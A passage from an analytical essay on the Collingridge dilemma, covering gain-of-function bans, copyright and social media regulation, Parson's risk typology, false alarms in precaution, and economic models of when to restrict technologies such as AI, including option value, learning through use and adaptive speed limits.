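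His third example is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous or contagious, often to learn how this could happen in nature. Parson wrote during a US funding pause that the government had announced in October 2014. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced the pause with a new framework for funding decisions. In June 2025 NIH again suspended potentially dangerous projects, and on 28 July 2026 the government banned federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) described the ban as the first explicit prohibition.

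*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) lists seven outcomes that can bring a project under the ban, including making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Agencies had 120 days to publish guidance, and the projects suspended in 2025 had to wait for it. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are too broad and will hamper the response to future outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The ban does not cover privately funded work, although a government working group will consider that work.

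In twelve years the United States has paused this research, allowed it, paused it again and banned federal support for it. Each change was easy to order because a single funder could stop paying. Collingridge expected people to understand a technology better as it became harder to control, but this research is still controllable and scientists still disagree about whether its benefits justify the risk.

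### One rule too early, another perhaps too late

Digital tape recorders could make perfect copies of a compact disc, and perfect copies of those copies. Record companies wanted protection before the machines became popular, and Congress provided it in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The law required digital audio recorders to include a circuit that blocked copies of copies, and required their makers to pay a small royalty. But it left out general-purpose computers. By 1999 people were swapping music files over the internet. That year a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because it copied its files from a computer's hard drive.

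Congress had the power to act and correctly predicted mass digital copying, but it was wrong about which machine people would use to do it. Collingridge had a broader kind of ignorance in mind, yet this mistake was enough to make the rule useless for its main purpose within seven years.

Social media grew under older, lighter rules, written before Facebook started in 2004. A 1996 American law protected websites from most liability for what their users posted, and a 1998 law required companies to get parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" among teenagers. Researchers still disagree about how much harm the platforms do on average, partly because they face the same problem Kehoe did in Mexico, that a comparison group is hard to find when nearly everyone has been exposed.

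Governments have begun to act without waiting for agreement. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. In the United States, families, school districts and states have sued the companies, and the first of the families' cases went before a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026. The plaintiffs blame the products' design rather than the posts, which helps them get around the 1996 law. It is not yet clear whether any of this protects teenagers. Control now means removing young people from platforms their friends already use, which it would not have meant in 2004.

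### Which risks have governments managed well?

Parson studied several decades of such cases, mostly environmental and safety risks, to find what the successes and the failures had in common. He sorted them into six kinds, judging each by how much people could know about the risk and how easily they could control it.

| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Managed better* | | | |
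| New technology, familiar way of doing harm | Good, because the pollutants are known | Contested, but easier over time | Exhaust fumes, industrial waste |
| Complex system with precaution built in | Weak, because serious accidents are rare | Strong, through a few skilled operators | Nuclear power, aviation, power grids |
| Extreme risk from research itself | Very weak; experts dispute whether it exists | Very strong, through funders and a small community | Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function, colliders |
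| *Managed worse* | | | |
| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Weak and disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Smog, acid rain, CFCs |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak until use is widespread | Weak, because rules must reach many users | Smartphones, social media |
| Loosely defined technology | Weakest, because one name covers many uses | Weak, because rules miss their target | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI |

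Parson's most useful conclusion is that a new kind of harm predicts difficulty with regulation better than a new technology. When a scientist discovers that a familiar product harms people in an unfamiliar way, the finding is uncertain at first, the manufacturers have a strong incentive to dispute it, and the government may have no law or agency suited to the problem. Parson treats climate change as an exception because scientists had understood the basic mechanism for more than a century. He attributes most of the later "controversy" to people who opposed controls because of their interests or ideology.

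Even a simple effect is hard to predict when the harm depends on how people respond. Drivers whose cars use less fuel tend to drive further, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. Rules about behaviour are also harder to enforce than rules about factories, and more likely to interfere with personal freedom. When a technology is loosely defined, it is also hard to say what a rule covers. Parson mentions attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, which scientists got around by changing their methods slightly. The 1992 recording law failed in a similar way, although its drafters thought they were regulating a clearly defined machine.

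The six kinds are less distinct than they look in the table. Car exhaust appears among the successes, as a familiar pollutant that governments cleaned up late, but smog from car exhaust appears among the difficult cases. Leaded petrol is even harder to place. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, which should have made it one of the easier risks, yet it took 50 years to control. It could be counted as a difficult case because harm from very small doses was a new discovery, which Parson's definition allows for. But if cases can be moved from one side to the other once the outcome is known, the scheme explains less than it seems to. Parson himself says that the kinds overlap and are not a taxonomy. They are more useful as questions to ask about a new risk than as a way to predict how governments will handle it.

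### How often do governments act on a false alarm?

Early action also goes wrong when the danger turns out not to exist. Critics of precaution say this happens constantly. For the European Environment Agency's second volume of case histories, published in 2013, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that writers had described as needless regulation and checked each against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence supported at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

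Only four cases passed. Of the others, the risk was real in 28, and scientists had not settled the question in 32. No regulator had acted in 11, critics had considered only part of the risk in 7, and the remaining 6 involved a trade-off between risks.

Two of the four have little to do with restricting a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned as badly as the year before. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. It vaccinated about 40 million people before suspending the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. The other two are closer to Collingridge's subject. In 1977 Congress required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats, though scientists now think the mechanism does not operate in people. The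 Food and Drug Administration stopped approving new uses of food irradiation in the late 1960s, then resumed in the 1980s after reviews found the food safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their count shows that complaints of over-regulation are unreliable, since the 88 cases include acid rain, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. But four in 88 is not the rate at which precaution fails, because the 88 are only the cases that somebody complained about, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in total. The number of false alarms also depends on the standard of proof. If half of the 32 unsettled cases involved regulation and eventually prove harmless, it rises from four to 20. And a rule that is far too strict for a small but real risk does not count as a false alarm.

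They also suggest that governments can correct needless rules quickly, but their examples don't support this very well. Food irradiation was delayed for more than a decade, and the saccharin warning stayed on packets until 2000.

### The missing cases

The agency's first volume has the opposite bias. It covers 14 hazards, and Hansen and Tickner say that warnings were missed in every case. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they could use. The second volume is somewhat broader, with five stories that show the benefits of responding quickly, according to PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk.

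Studying only disasters can make late control look inevitable even if it is unusual. Suppose 20 new technologies each carry a serious hazard, and regulators deal with 15 of them before much harm occurs. A historian who studies the well-known disasters will find only the other five, and will see ignored warnings and delayed action in every one. The 15 successes will be recorded in government files, if at all. A fairer study would start with a list made before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every chemical a country registered in a particular year, and follow every item on it.

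Sometimes we can see what early control prevented because another country allowed the technology. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the company's safety data were inadequate. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects. West Germany had allowed it in 1957, and thousands of children there and in other countries were born with damaged limbs. If every country had refused it, her decision would probably now look like a minor delay over paperwork.

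## Is the choice between too early and too late a real one?

Some critics think the historical record fits the dilemma only loosely because Collingridge offered a false choice. Croy tries to escape the dilemma by "slipping between the horns". He thinks predictions become reliable gradually, so there should be a period when people know something and can still act on it.

His example is the electric car in 1990. Hardly anyone owned one, yet forecasters could say far more about it than they could have said about the petrol car in 1908. They had eighty years of experience with traffic jams, accidents and suburbs, none of which depend much on how cars are powered.

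The example also supports Collingridge's argument a little. Forecasters could tell that electric cars would get stuck in traffic because the roads, suburbs and driving habits already existed, and those were the hardest things to change. Experience with an older technology helps people foresee the effects of a new one partly because the new one is built around things that are already hard to change. The questions still open in 1990 were narrower, such as how to build the batteries and where to charge them.

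Croy's advice depends on how much people know. If they know nothing, they may as well choose a design at random. If they know a little, they should pursue several different designs, and as more of their predictions come true, they can concentrate on the best. But this works only if the period between too early and too late lasts long enough for someone to use it.

### When knowledge and freedom overlap

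*Technology in Society*, a chapter of an online university textbook, describes the ability to anticipate a technology's effects and the ability to control them as inversely related. On a graph over time, knowledge would start near zero and rise, while ease of change would start high and fall. The curves have to cross somewhere, so gradual learning guarantees a middle period between too early and too late. That period may not be useful, though, because both curves may be low when they cross, leaving people with only a vague suspicion about something they can barely change.

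The period between too early and too late is useful only if people learn enough to justify a restriction before it becomes too expensive to be worth imposing. Suppose that 1 percent of a product's eventual users have it at launch and that the number doubles every two years. Changing the product is affordable until 32 percent have it, in year 10. The product causes an illness that appears after a year of use, and researchers can prove the link once 4 percent of eventual users have had the product for that long. They can do so in year 5, which leaves five years to act. If the illness takes ten years to appear, they can't prove the link until year 14, four years too late.

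More generally, if the number of users doubles every *D* years and the harm takes *L* years to appear, the proof arrives in year 2*D* + *L* and change stops being affordable in year 5*D*. That leaves 3*D* − *L* years to act.

| Users double every | Harm appears after | Proof arrives | Change affordable until | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 years |
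| 2 years | 10 years | Year 14 | Year 10 | None (4 years late) |
| 4 years | 10 years | Year 18 | Year 20 | 2 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | Year 2 | Year 2.5 | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 year | Year 1.5 | Year 1.25 | None (3 months late) |

A harm that takes only a year to appear can still be discovered too late to act on if the product spreads fast enough. Slower spread helps in these examples, but it would not help if researchers needed to study 40 percent of eventual users to find the harm, because the product becomes too expensive to change once 32 percent have adopted it, however long that takes.

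Wider use of a technology produces both evidence of its effects and resistance to changing it. This is the main reason to expect that, fairly often, a technology will be hard to change by the time its effects are understood. Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, expand it and work it into social and economic life. Croy accepts something similar about teaching software, whose developers may have to put it into at least partial use to find out what it does.

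People also decide how much proof they need. If a court requires evidence from 16 percent of users instead of 4, the five years in the first example shrink to one. If the hazard is familiar from an older product, people may know enough before launch and have the whole ten years. They also have longer to act if the harm is worse, because a worse harm justifies a more expensive change.

In practice, knowledge of a technology's effects and the difficulty of changing it also rise less steadily than the dilemma implies. Industry funding held back knowledge about leaded petrol for decades. Change later became easier again when General Motors needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters, which suggests that a society that misses its first chance to control a technology may get another.

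Nordmann doubts that anyone should look for the right moment, because at that moment people would have to know enough about the distant future to turn side effects into intended results. He argues that people create the conditions in which the future will happen, which is very different from steering it. They can try something without a forecast and keep adjusting as they observe the results.

He is right that no single decision has to settle everything. But each round of observation takes time, and use may keep growing meanwhile. If a product reaches a third of its eventual users before the first round ends, adjustments may already be too expensive.

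### Are technology and society separate?

The two curves describe a technology and a society that are separate, with the technology affecting society and society trying to control the technology from outside. Kiran (2011), in *Responsible design*, calls this an "externalist" framework and argues that technology and society define each other. Genus and Stirling trace the same criticism of Collingridge to Johnston in 1984. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare the outside view to that of an engineer who watches a machine tool, predicts what it will do and adjusts it.

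Kiran (2012), in *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?*, develops the point through a Dutch project on telecare, the use of communications technology to look after patients at home. He objects to settling ethical questions in advance by writing technical requirements for the designers. Patients and staff help to decide what a device is for by using it, and he wants designers to leave them room to do so. For example, the specifications of a camera in a patient's home can't determine whether it will help a nurse see who most needs a visit or give managers an excuse to cut visits.

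Collingridge replied to his critics in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling find this somewhat defensive, but his account of entrenchment supports him. His hedging circle, for instance, involves planners, forecasts and customers. Elsewhere, though, he treated technologies as if people could examine them in isolation. In *Critical Decision Making* (1982), quoted by Croy, he wrote that flexibility is "to be judged from the system itself", without information about how the system will interact with its surroundings. The car's flexibility can't be judged that way. A household can get rid of a car about as easily now as in 1908, but it may now need one because the nearest job is twenty miles away.

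If a harm comes partly from how people use a device, they may be able to reduce it quite late by changing their practices without altering the device. This eases the power problem but worsens the information problem, because designers' intentions become a poor guide to what will happen. Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, gives the example of ARPANET, a closed network for academic and military use that grew into the internet. Johnston and Kiran have a good case against treating a technology and its use as two separate things, but the tension between knowing a technology's effects and being able to change them doesn't depend on that separation.

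### When the standards change too

People who wait until a technology's effects are clear may not be able to judge it neutrally, because the technology can change the values they use to judge it. By 1930, after years of campaigning by car clubs and manufacturers, most Americans thought streets were mainly for motor traffic. Anyone who had waited until then to ask the public about the car would have been asking people whose standards had already changed.

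In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) looked for this kind of change as it happened by studying online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a small display and a camera that Google began selling to early users in 2013. People in these discussions applied an existing idea of privacy to the device, but they also gave privacy new meanings in response to it. For instance, someone who objects to a stranger wearing the glasses in a bar is claiming a kind of privacy in public that they may never have had to put into words before.

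Kudina and Verbeek call this "morality in the making", and think studying it allows a modest form of anticipation. Researchers can watch how people argue about a device while it is still rare and see how their values may be changing. Online discussions are a limited source because the people in them chose to take part. Google also stopped selling Glass to the general public in January 2015, so nobody found out what privacy would have come to mean if the device had become common.

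This adds to the information problem. In 2013 a government could have forecast exactly how many people would be filmed without knowing how much they would eventually mind. Sollie calls this moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how to weigh competing values, in addition to uncertainty about the facts. Changing attitudes also make later evidence harder to interpret. If people stop objecting to being filmed, the harm may have gone away, or they may just have got used to it.

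This doubt applies much less to many harms. Growing up with leaded petrol did not make people think lead poisoning was acceptable. Changing values matter most for things like privacy and manners, where the harm depends in large part on people's attitudes.

### Can purposes be known early?

Liebert and Schmidt accept that people can't foresee most consequences, but they think people can know and debate what a line of research is for. Much modern science, including what used to count as basic research, has practical goals from the start, and funding programmes often state them.

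In *Technology and the future*, Schmidt (2022) turns this into a method called prospective technology assessment. Scientists, engineers, funders and politicians work together to examine a field's aims and try to separate what it could realistically achieve from hype. He also thinks they can identify some risks very early, because many new technologies combine or extend older ones.

Schmidt tries the method on synthetic biology, which aims to design organisms for particular jobs. In 2010 the geneticist Craig Venter and his team announced a bacterial cell controlled by a genome they had synthesised. Venter suggested that designed cells might replace oil and capture carbon dioxide, while his critics accused him of playing God. Schmidt sets both claims aside and argues that researchers in the field are trying to make technology that organises itself. He can then raise the concern, before most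 of the products exist, that people would find it hard to assess or control a system that does so much on its own.

That is useful to know early, although it doesn't identify which organism might cause trouble or how. A technology's purpose is a much poorer guide to its side effects. A committee examining the purpose of CFCs in 1930 would have had good reason to approve them. Debating purposes works better when the purpose itself is the problem, as with a new weapon.

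The debate can also make a doubtful project look more serious. Nordmann warned in 2010 that, for all anyone knew, assessments of nanomedicine served mainly to make its promises more credible. But the debate is well timed, because at this stage a funder can change direction by turning down a proposal.

### Is it an argument for early control?

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who thinks innovators should generally not need prior approval, suspects that the dilemma is a disguised argument for regulation. He regards it as the pacing problem restated, with more emphasis on how technologies become part of social life and an unstated remedy of controlling them early. In his view, many scholars who cite it favour the precautionary principle under names such as "anticipatory governance", and they seldom explain exactly what rules they want.

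Thierer is wrong to equate the Collingridge dilemma with the pacing problem, because faster lawmaking would solve only the pacing problem. He is more convincing about how people use the dilemma. Anyone who quotes only the part about late control being slow and costly can argue for acting now. But Collingridge also wrote that people know too little early on to "warrant" control, and an opponent of regulation can quote that just as easily. The argument as a whole gives no general reason to prefer early restriction.

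Thierer has something in common with Collingridge, because he expects societies to muddle through by adapting, as they have before. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made "muddling through" a respectable term for making policy in small steps, and Genus and Stirling describe him as a particularly strong influence on Collingridge. But Collingridge thought people should avoid decisions that they can't take in small steps, whereas Thierer is more confident that people will adapt to whatever comes.

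Thierer also sees a hint of technological determinism in discussions of the dilemma. He would have a point if every technology had to go straight from being poorly understood to being hard to change, but the history of CFCs shows that this is not so. Sollie goes further and argues that the dilemma is not really a dilemma. He is right in the strict logical sense, because people sometimes know enough to act while they are still free to do so. It is still defensible to say that wider use tends to produce evidence of harm and resistance to control at the same time, so the evidence often comes too late. How often this happens depends on the technology, and above all on whether its harms become apparent faster than it spreads.

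## Is it better to act before the effects are known, or to wait?

When a technology may be harmful, a government can restrict it on weak evidence or wait for better evidence. Economists have built formal models of this choice, several of them with AI in mind. They reach conflicting conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm and how much people can undo once they know.

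### The value of waiting

Waiting can be the better choice even when acting now would do more good than harm. Suppose a new rule would make an industry spend £60 million on equipment it could never resell. There is a 50 percent chance that the industry's product is dangerous, in which case the rule would prevent £200 million of harm. If the product is safe, the rule achieves nothing. On average, introducing the rule now would prevent £100 million of harm at a cost of £60 million, a net gain of £40 million.

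Now suppose that a year of research would settle whether the product is dangerous, and that a dangerous product would do £20 million of its harm during that year. A government that waits has a 50 percent chance of finding that the product is dangerous, in which case it introduces the rule and gains £120 million. If the product is safe, the government introduces no rule and the industry avoids a pointless expense. Waiting is therefore worth £60 million on average, which is £20 million more than acting at once. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

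In *The Value of Waiting*, the policy analyst Will Rinehart (2025) applies this idea to AI. Regulators hold what he calls a "regulatory real option", meaning they can use their authority now or keep it for later. A rule has to be good enough to make up for the flexibility lost by adopting it. He thinks that when technology moves faster than the law, it is often best to wait and see where problems arise. AI in the United States would still be regulated in the meantime, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on it, as do consumer protection law and a series of court cases. He acknowledges that waiting has a downside for businesses, which can't tell what rules they will face.

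The argument works in the example because a year's delay costs little. But the product might do more harm in that year, or the rule might become more expensive as more factories depend on the product. Waiting is better only if the year's harm and the later cost of the rule total less than £120 million. With £20 million of harm, the government should act now if delay would raise the cost of the rule from £60 million to more than £100 million.

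That rise in cost is Collingridge's power problem, and Rinehart says little about it. He writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but detecting a danger helps only if someone can still do something about it.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

The economist Robert Pindyck studied the same problem for pollution in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998). He explains that a policy may commit society to costs it can't recover, such as new filters for power stations, which is a reason to wait. But pollution may also do irreparable damage, and that is a reason to act early. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation leaves out both kinds of irreversibility.

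In his main example, society could eliminate emissions of 300,000 tons a year for $2 billion. The accumulated pollution decays by 2 percent a year. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year, but that figure rises or falls unpredictably, typically by about 20 percent in a year. Acting is worthwhile under an ordinary calculation once the damage exceeds $16 a ton, and at $20 the net gain is $0.5 billion. But the option to act later is worth more, at $0.78 billion, so society does better to wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton.

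If the pollution never decayed, that threshold would fall to about $21 under Pindyck's formula. Permanent damage is a reason to act sooner, but uncertainty still doubles the threshold, which would be about $11 without uncertainty.

In all of Pindyck's models, more uncertainty means a longer delay before adopting a policy. This result depends on the assumption that none of a policy's cost can be recovered, which Pindyck admits may be extreme. The assumption nearly holds for a rule that makes firms rebuild their factories, but not for one that makes them report accidents, because the government can repeal the reporting rule and most of the expense will stop.

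Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, also describes an earlier model by Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent but the policy has no unrecoverable costs. In that model, people should pollute less at first if they expect to learn quickly. If some of the policy's costs are also unrecoverable, uncertainty can justify polluting either less or more at first, and Pindyck says he knows of no easy formula for telling which. Permanent pollution and unrecoverable costs both matter more when uncertainty is large and likely to be resolved soon.

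In Pindyck's models, information arrives as time passes, whatever people do. With a new technology, people may learn little until they use it.

### If time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a formal case for adopting AI slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, and some of the sectors that have adopted it then can't switch back. The more capable the technology has become by then, the more damage it does.

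They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a random time that doesn't depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore evidence that none is coming, and people get this evidence without taking any risk. In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and such a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up as confidence grows.

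Adoption in the example is very slow. Half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. With the old technology, output grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

The more promising technology should take longer to spread, partly because its potential for damage also grows faster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up little by comparison. Only the dangerous sectors should wait longer when growth is faster. By their formula, the safest sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about nine years and the slower-growing one after about eighteen.

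These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they say such numbers are hugely uncertain. A more robust result is that private firms tend to adopt new technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages a democracy.

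The assumption that evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology fits some harms better than others. Chemists worked out the danger of CFCs without studying the people who used them, but the effects of social media on teenagers would probably be harder to discover without observing users. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge in their conclusion that early adoption may help people learn about a technology.

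### If use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in the first period, sees whether any harm appears, and then chooses again. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption, so 30 percent adoption gives a 30 percent chance.

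The following numbers are an illustration. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period. There is a 0.2 chance that the technology is harmful, and if it is, each unit also does damage of 4. The planner multiplies second-period results by 0.9, because they come later. Call the level of first-period adoption *x*, where 1 is full adoption, and let *q* be the chance that harmful adoption cannot be undone. Gans considers only the cases where *q* is 0 or 1, but values in between are useful too. The planner's expected payoff has three parts:

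1. In the first period, each unit brings 1 and does expected damage of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. This part is worth 0.2*x*.
2. If no harm appears, the planner adopts fully in the second period. The chance of this is 1 − 0.2*x*, which is also the expected benefit. The chance that the technology is harmful but nobody has noticed is 0.2(1 − *x*), and the damage is then 4. Benefit minus expected damage comes to 0.2 + 0.6*x*, or 0.18 + 0.54*x* after multiplying by 0.9.
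3. If harm does appear, which has a chance of 0.2*x*, the planner wants to stop. With probability *q* this is impossible, and society loses 3 (damage of 4 less the benefit of 1) on each of the *x* units it has adopted. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2*x* × *q* × 3*x*, or 0.54*qx*².

Adding the first two parts and subtracting the third gives 0.18 + 0.74*x* − 0.54*qx*².

If adoption can always be undone (*q* = 0), the planner should adopt fully, for a payoff of 0.92. A pause would only delay the benefits and the evidence. If adoption can never be undone (*q* = 1), the best level is about 69 percent, with a payoff of 0.43. Full adoption would then bring only 0.38, the same as if the planner had learned nothing, because the planner could not act on the evidence when it arrived.

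The most interesting case for Collingridge's argument is when adoption becomes harder to undo as it spreads. If *q* equals *x*, the best level of adoption is about 68 percent and the payoff is 0.51. The planner is better off than when nothing can be undone, but adopts no more widely, because each extra unit of adoption increases both the harm that may become permanent and the chance that it will.

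The answer changes again if time alone reveals the harm, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Suppose that adoption can't be undone and that any harm has a fixed chance of being discovered between the two periods. Each unit of early adoption brings an immediate gain of 0.2 but carries an expected loss of 0.54 times that chance. The planner should adopt nothing at first if the chance is above about 37 percent, and adopt fully if it is lower.

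| What reveals harm | Can harmful adoption be undone? | Best first-period adoption | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Always | 100% | 0.92 |
| Use | Half the time | 100% | 0.65 |
| Use | Less often as adoption grows | 68% | 0.51 |
| Use | Never | 69% | 0.43 |
| Time, with a 50% chance of discovery | Never | 0% | 0.45 |
| Time, with a 20% chance of discovery | Never | 100% | 0.38 |

The planner in these examples starts with a 20 percent chance of harm. Adoption is justified below 25 percent even if the planner learns nothing from it, so the planner would adopt anyway. If use reveals harm and adoption can be undone, adopting fully to find out is worthwhile below about 39 percent. If adoption can't be undone, even a partial trial stops being worthwhile at about 29 percent.

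(In general terms, with benefit *b*, damage *d*, chance of harm *µ* and discount factor *δ*, the 39 percent is (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*). The 69 percent is [*b* − *µd* + *δµ*(*d* − *b*)] / [2*δµ*(*d* − *b*)]. A January 2024 draft of Gans's paper prints different formulas, which would give 61 and 94 percent, but they don't follow from the payoffs in the same draft.)

The case for learning through use also has a limit when the possible harm is very large. With a 20 percent chance of harm, full adoption in the first period stops being worthwhile once the damage would be more than 8.6 times the benefit. This is true even if the planner can fully reverse the adoption before the second period, because the first period's damage has already happened.

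So a lot depends on what people can learn about a technology before it is widely used. Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks it works when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as in the world, as drugs and building materials often do. It works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, generative AI may discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but it may eventually give them new ways to learn. A short trial might pick up only the harm.

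Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course. A regulator first decides whether an AI system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator decides whether to release the system or withdraw it. This approach is most useful when the harm can be detected in a small group of users. If the harm appears only with widespread use, a successful trial may give false reassurance.

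### An adaptive speed limit

In practice, people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and firms often know more than regulators. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines these features in one model. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. Larger scale and the passage of time both produce information, and some facts may take both to discover, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for years.

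The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to go ahead because it either bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain. Suppose society gains 1 if the technology is safe and loses 3 if it is harmful. Ignoring anything still to be learned, society should stop if the chance of harm is above 25 percent. If the firm gains the same 1 but would bear only a third of the loss, it will continue until the chance reaches 50 percent.

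The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows, how quickly it learns or exactly what it wants. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that does best in the worst case. They find that this rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period and adjusts the cap as the regulator learns more. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap without paying tax, but faces an infinite penalty if it exceeds the cap.

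The regulator sets the cap at the speed at which it would scale up the technology itself, using only its own information. If the firm goes as fast as the cap allows, society does as well as it would under the regulator's direct control. If the firm goes slower, it has presumably seen something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping later. Because the firm is keener to go ahead than society is, any reason that makes the firm hold back is good enough for society too, so the regulator benefits from the firm's private knowledge without having to ask for it.

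A tax that rises with scale doesn't work as well in the worst case. It may make the firm stop because the tax is too high, even when the firm's information is good. It may also fail to stop a firm that is only slightly too confident. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this problem "weak optimism". If a technology's harms are rare but extreme, each year without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, perhaps just enough to continue when society would stop. Without a strict limit, worst-case losses can be unlimited.

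The later paper also proves that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee. A rule is time-consistent, roughly, if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would be at least as good in every case and better in some. If a policy is not time-consistent, the regulator might later want to abandon it, and a firm that expected this could slow down or speed up to influence the next policy.

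The guarantee is limited by what the regulator itself knows. A regulator that learns nothing has no reason to move the cap, even if the firm has discovered that the technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this a reason for regulators to build expertise.

Slower scaling can also give people time to reduce the harm through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit remains the best rule if a dangerous technology may become safe over time but is less likely to do so at larger scale.

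*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is about when to schedule an extra period of safety research as AI models become more capable. Early research protects people for longer. Later research may be more productive because stronger models can help with it, and its findings have less time to go out of date. It is best to do the research first unless stronger models would make it more productive and early findings would go out of date. Even then, the danger in the meantime may outweigh the advantage of waiting.

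### What the models leave out

The results depend heavily on whether adoption can be undone, but the models don't include what makes it hard to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of being unable to switch back, and Gans says that the reason for irreversibility is "left unmodelled".

A related paper by Gans, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), offers a partial explanation: alternatives fall behind. Early heavy-water nuclear reactors were cheaper to run than light-water ones and probably safer. But the light-water design was developed for submarines, so private companies invested in it and other designs lagged. Gans finds that, instead of funding research on the alternatives, it can sometimes be better to put more money into the leading technology until it is good enough to be worth using despite its harms. That would protect society from having to give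 up a useful technology, but it would also make the technology harder to replace.

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) agrees with Gans that people learn about harm mainly through use, but argues that the same use may give the industry enough political power to block the rules by the time a policymaker knows which ones are needed. He cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. Callander doesn't solve a model, but the case above in which *q* equals *x* is a simple version of his argument.

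In that case, a planner can also go wrong by treating the chance of being stuck as fixed. Adopting more now makes it less likely that a later government can undo the adoption if it proves harmful. At the best level of adoption, 68 percent, the chance that harmful adoption can't be undone is also 68 percent. If the planner assumed that it would stay there, full adoption would come out best in the formula, with an expected payoff of about 0.55. But full adoption would raise the chance to 100 percent, and the payoff would be 0.38.

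The models also overstate how easily people learn about a technology's effects. In Gans's model, wider use automatically produces better evidence, but this did not happen with leaded petrol while the industry paid for all the research. In the worked example, poor evidence can even justify wider adoption. If adoption can't be undone and even full adoption has only a one in four chance of revealing harm, the planner should adopt fully instead of stopping at 69 percent, because holding back to see what happens would gain little. An industry that keeps the evidence weak can therefore make rapid adoption look sensible.

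A single planner makes the decisions in Gans's model, but in reality each country makes its own. A country can learn from harm that appears elsewhere, so each has some reason to let others experiment first, and too few may experiment as a result. Gans also leaves out the possibility that AI will concentrate economic and political power. He doubts that learning more about the technology would do much to solve that problem.

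The speed limit requires a regulator that can enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo model enforcement as an infinite penalty, which no firm would risk. Real penalties are smaller and less certain. If a firm would gain £100 million by exceeding the limit and faces a 10 percent chance of a £500 million fine, it will probably exceed the limit. The regulator would also have to measure the technology's scale, which is difficult if the firm controls the information.

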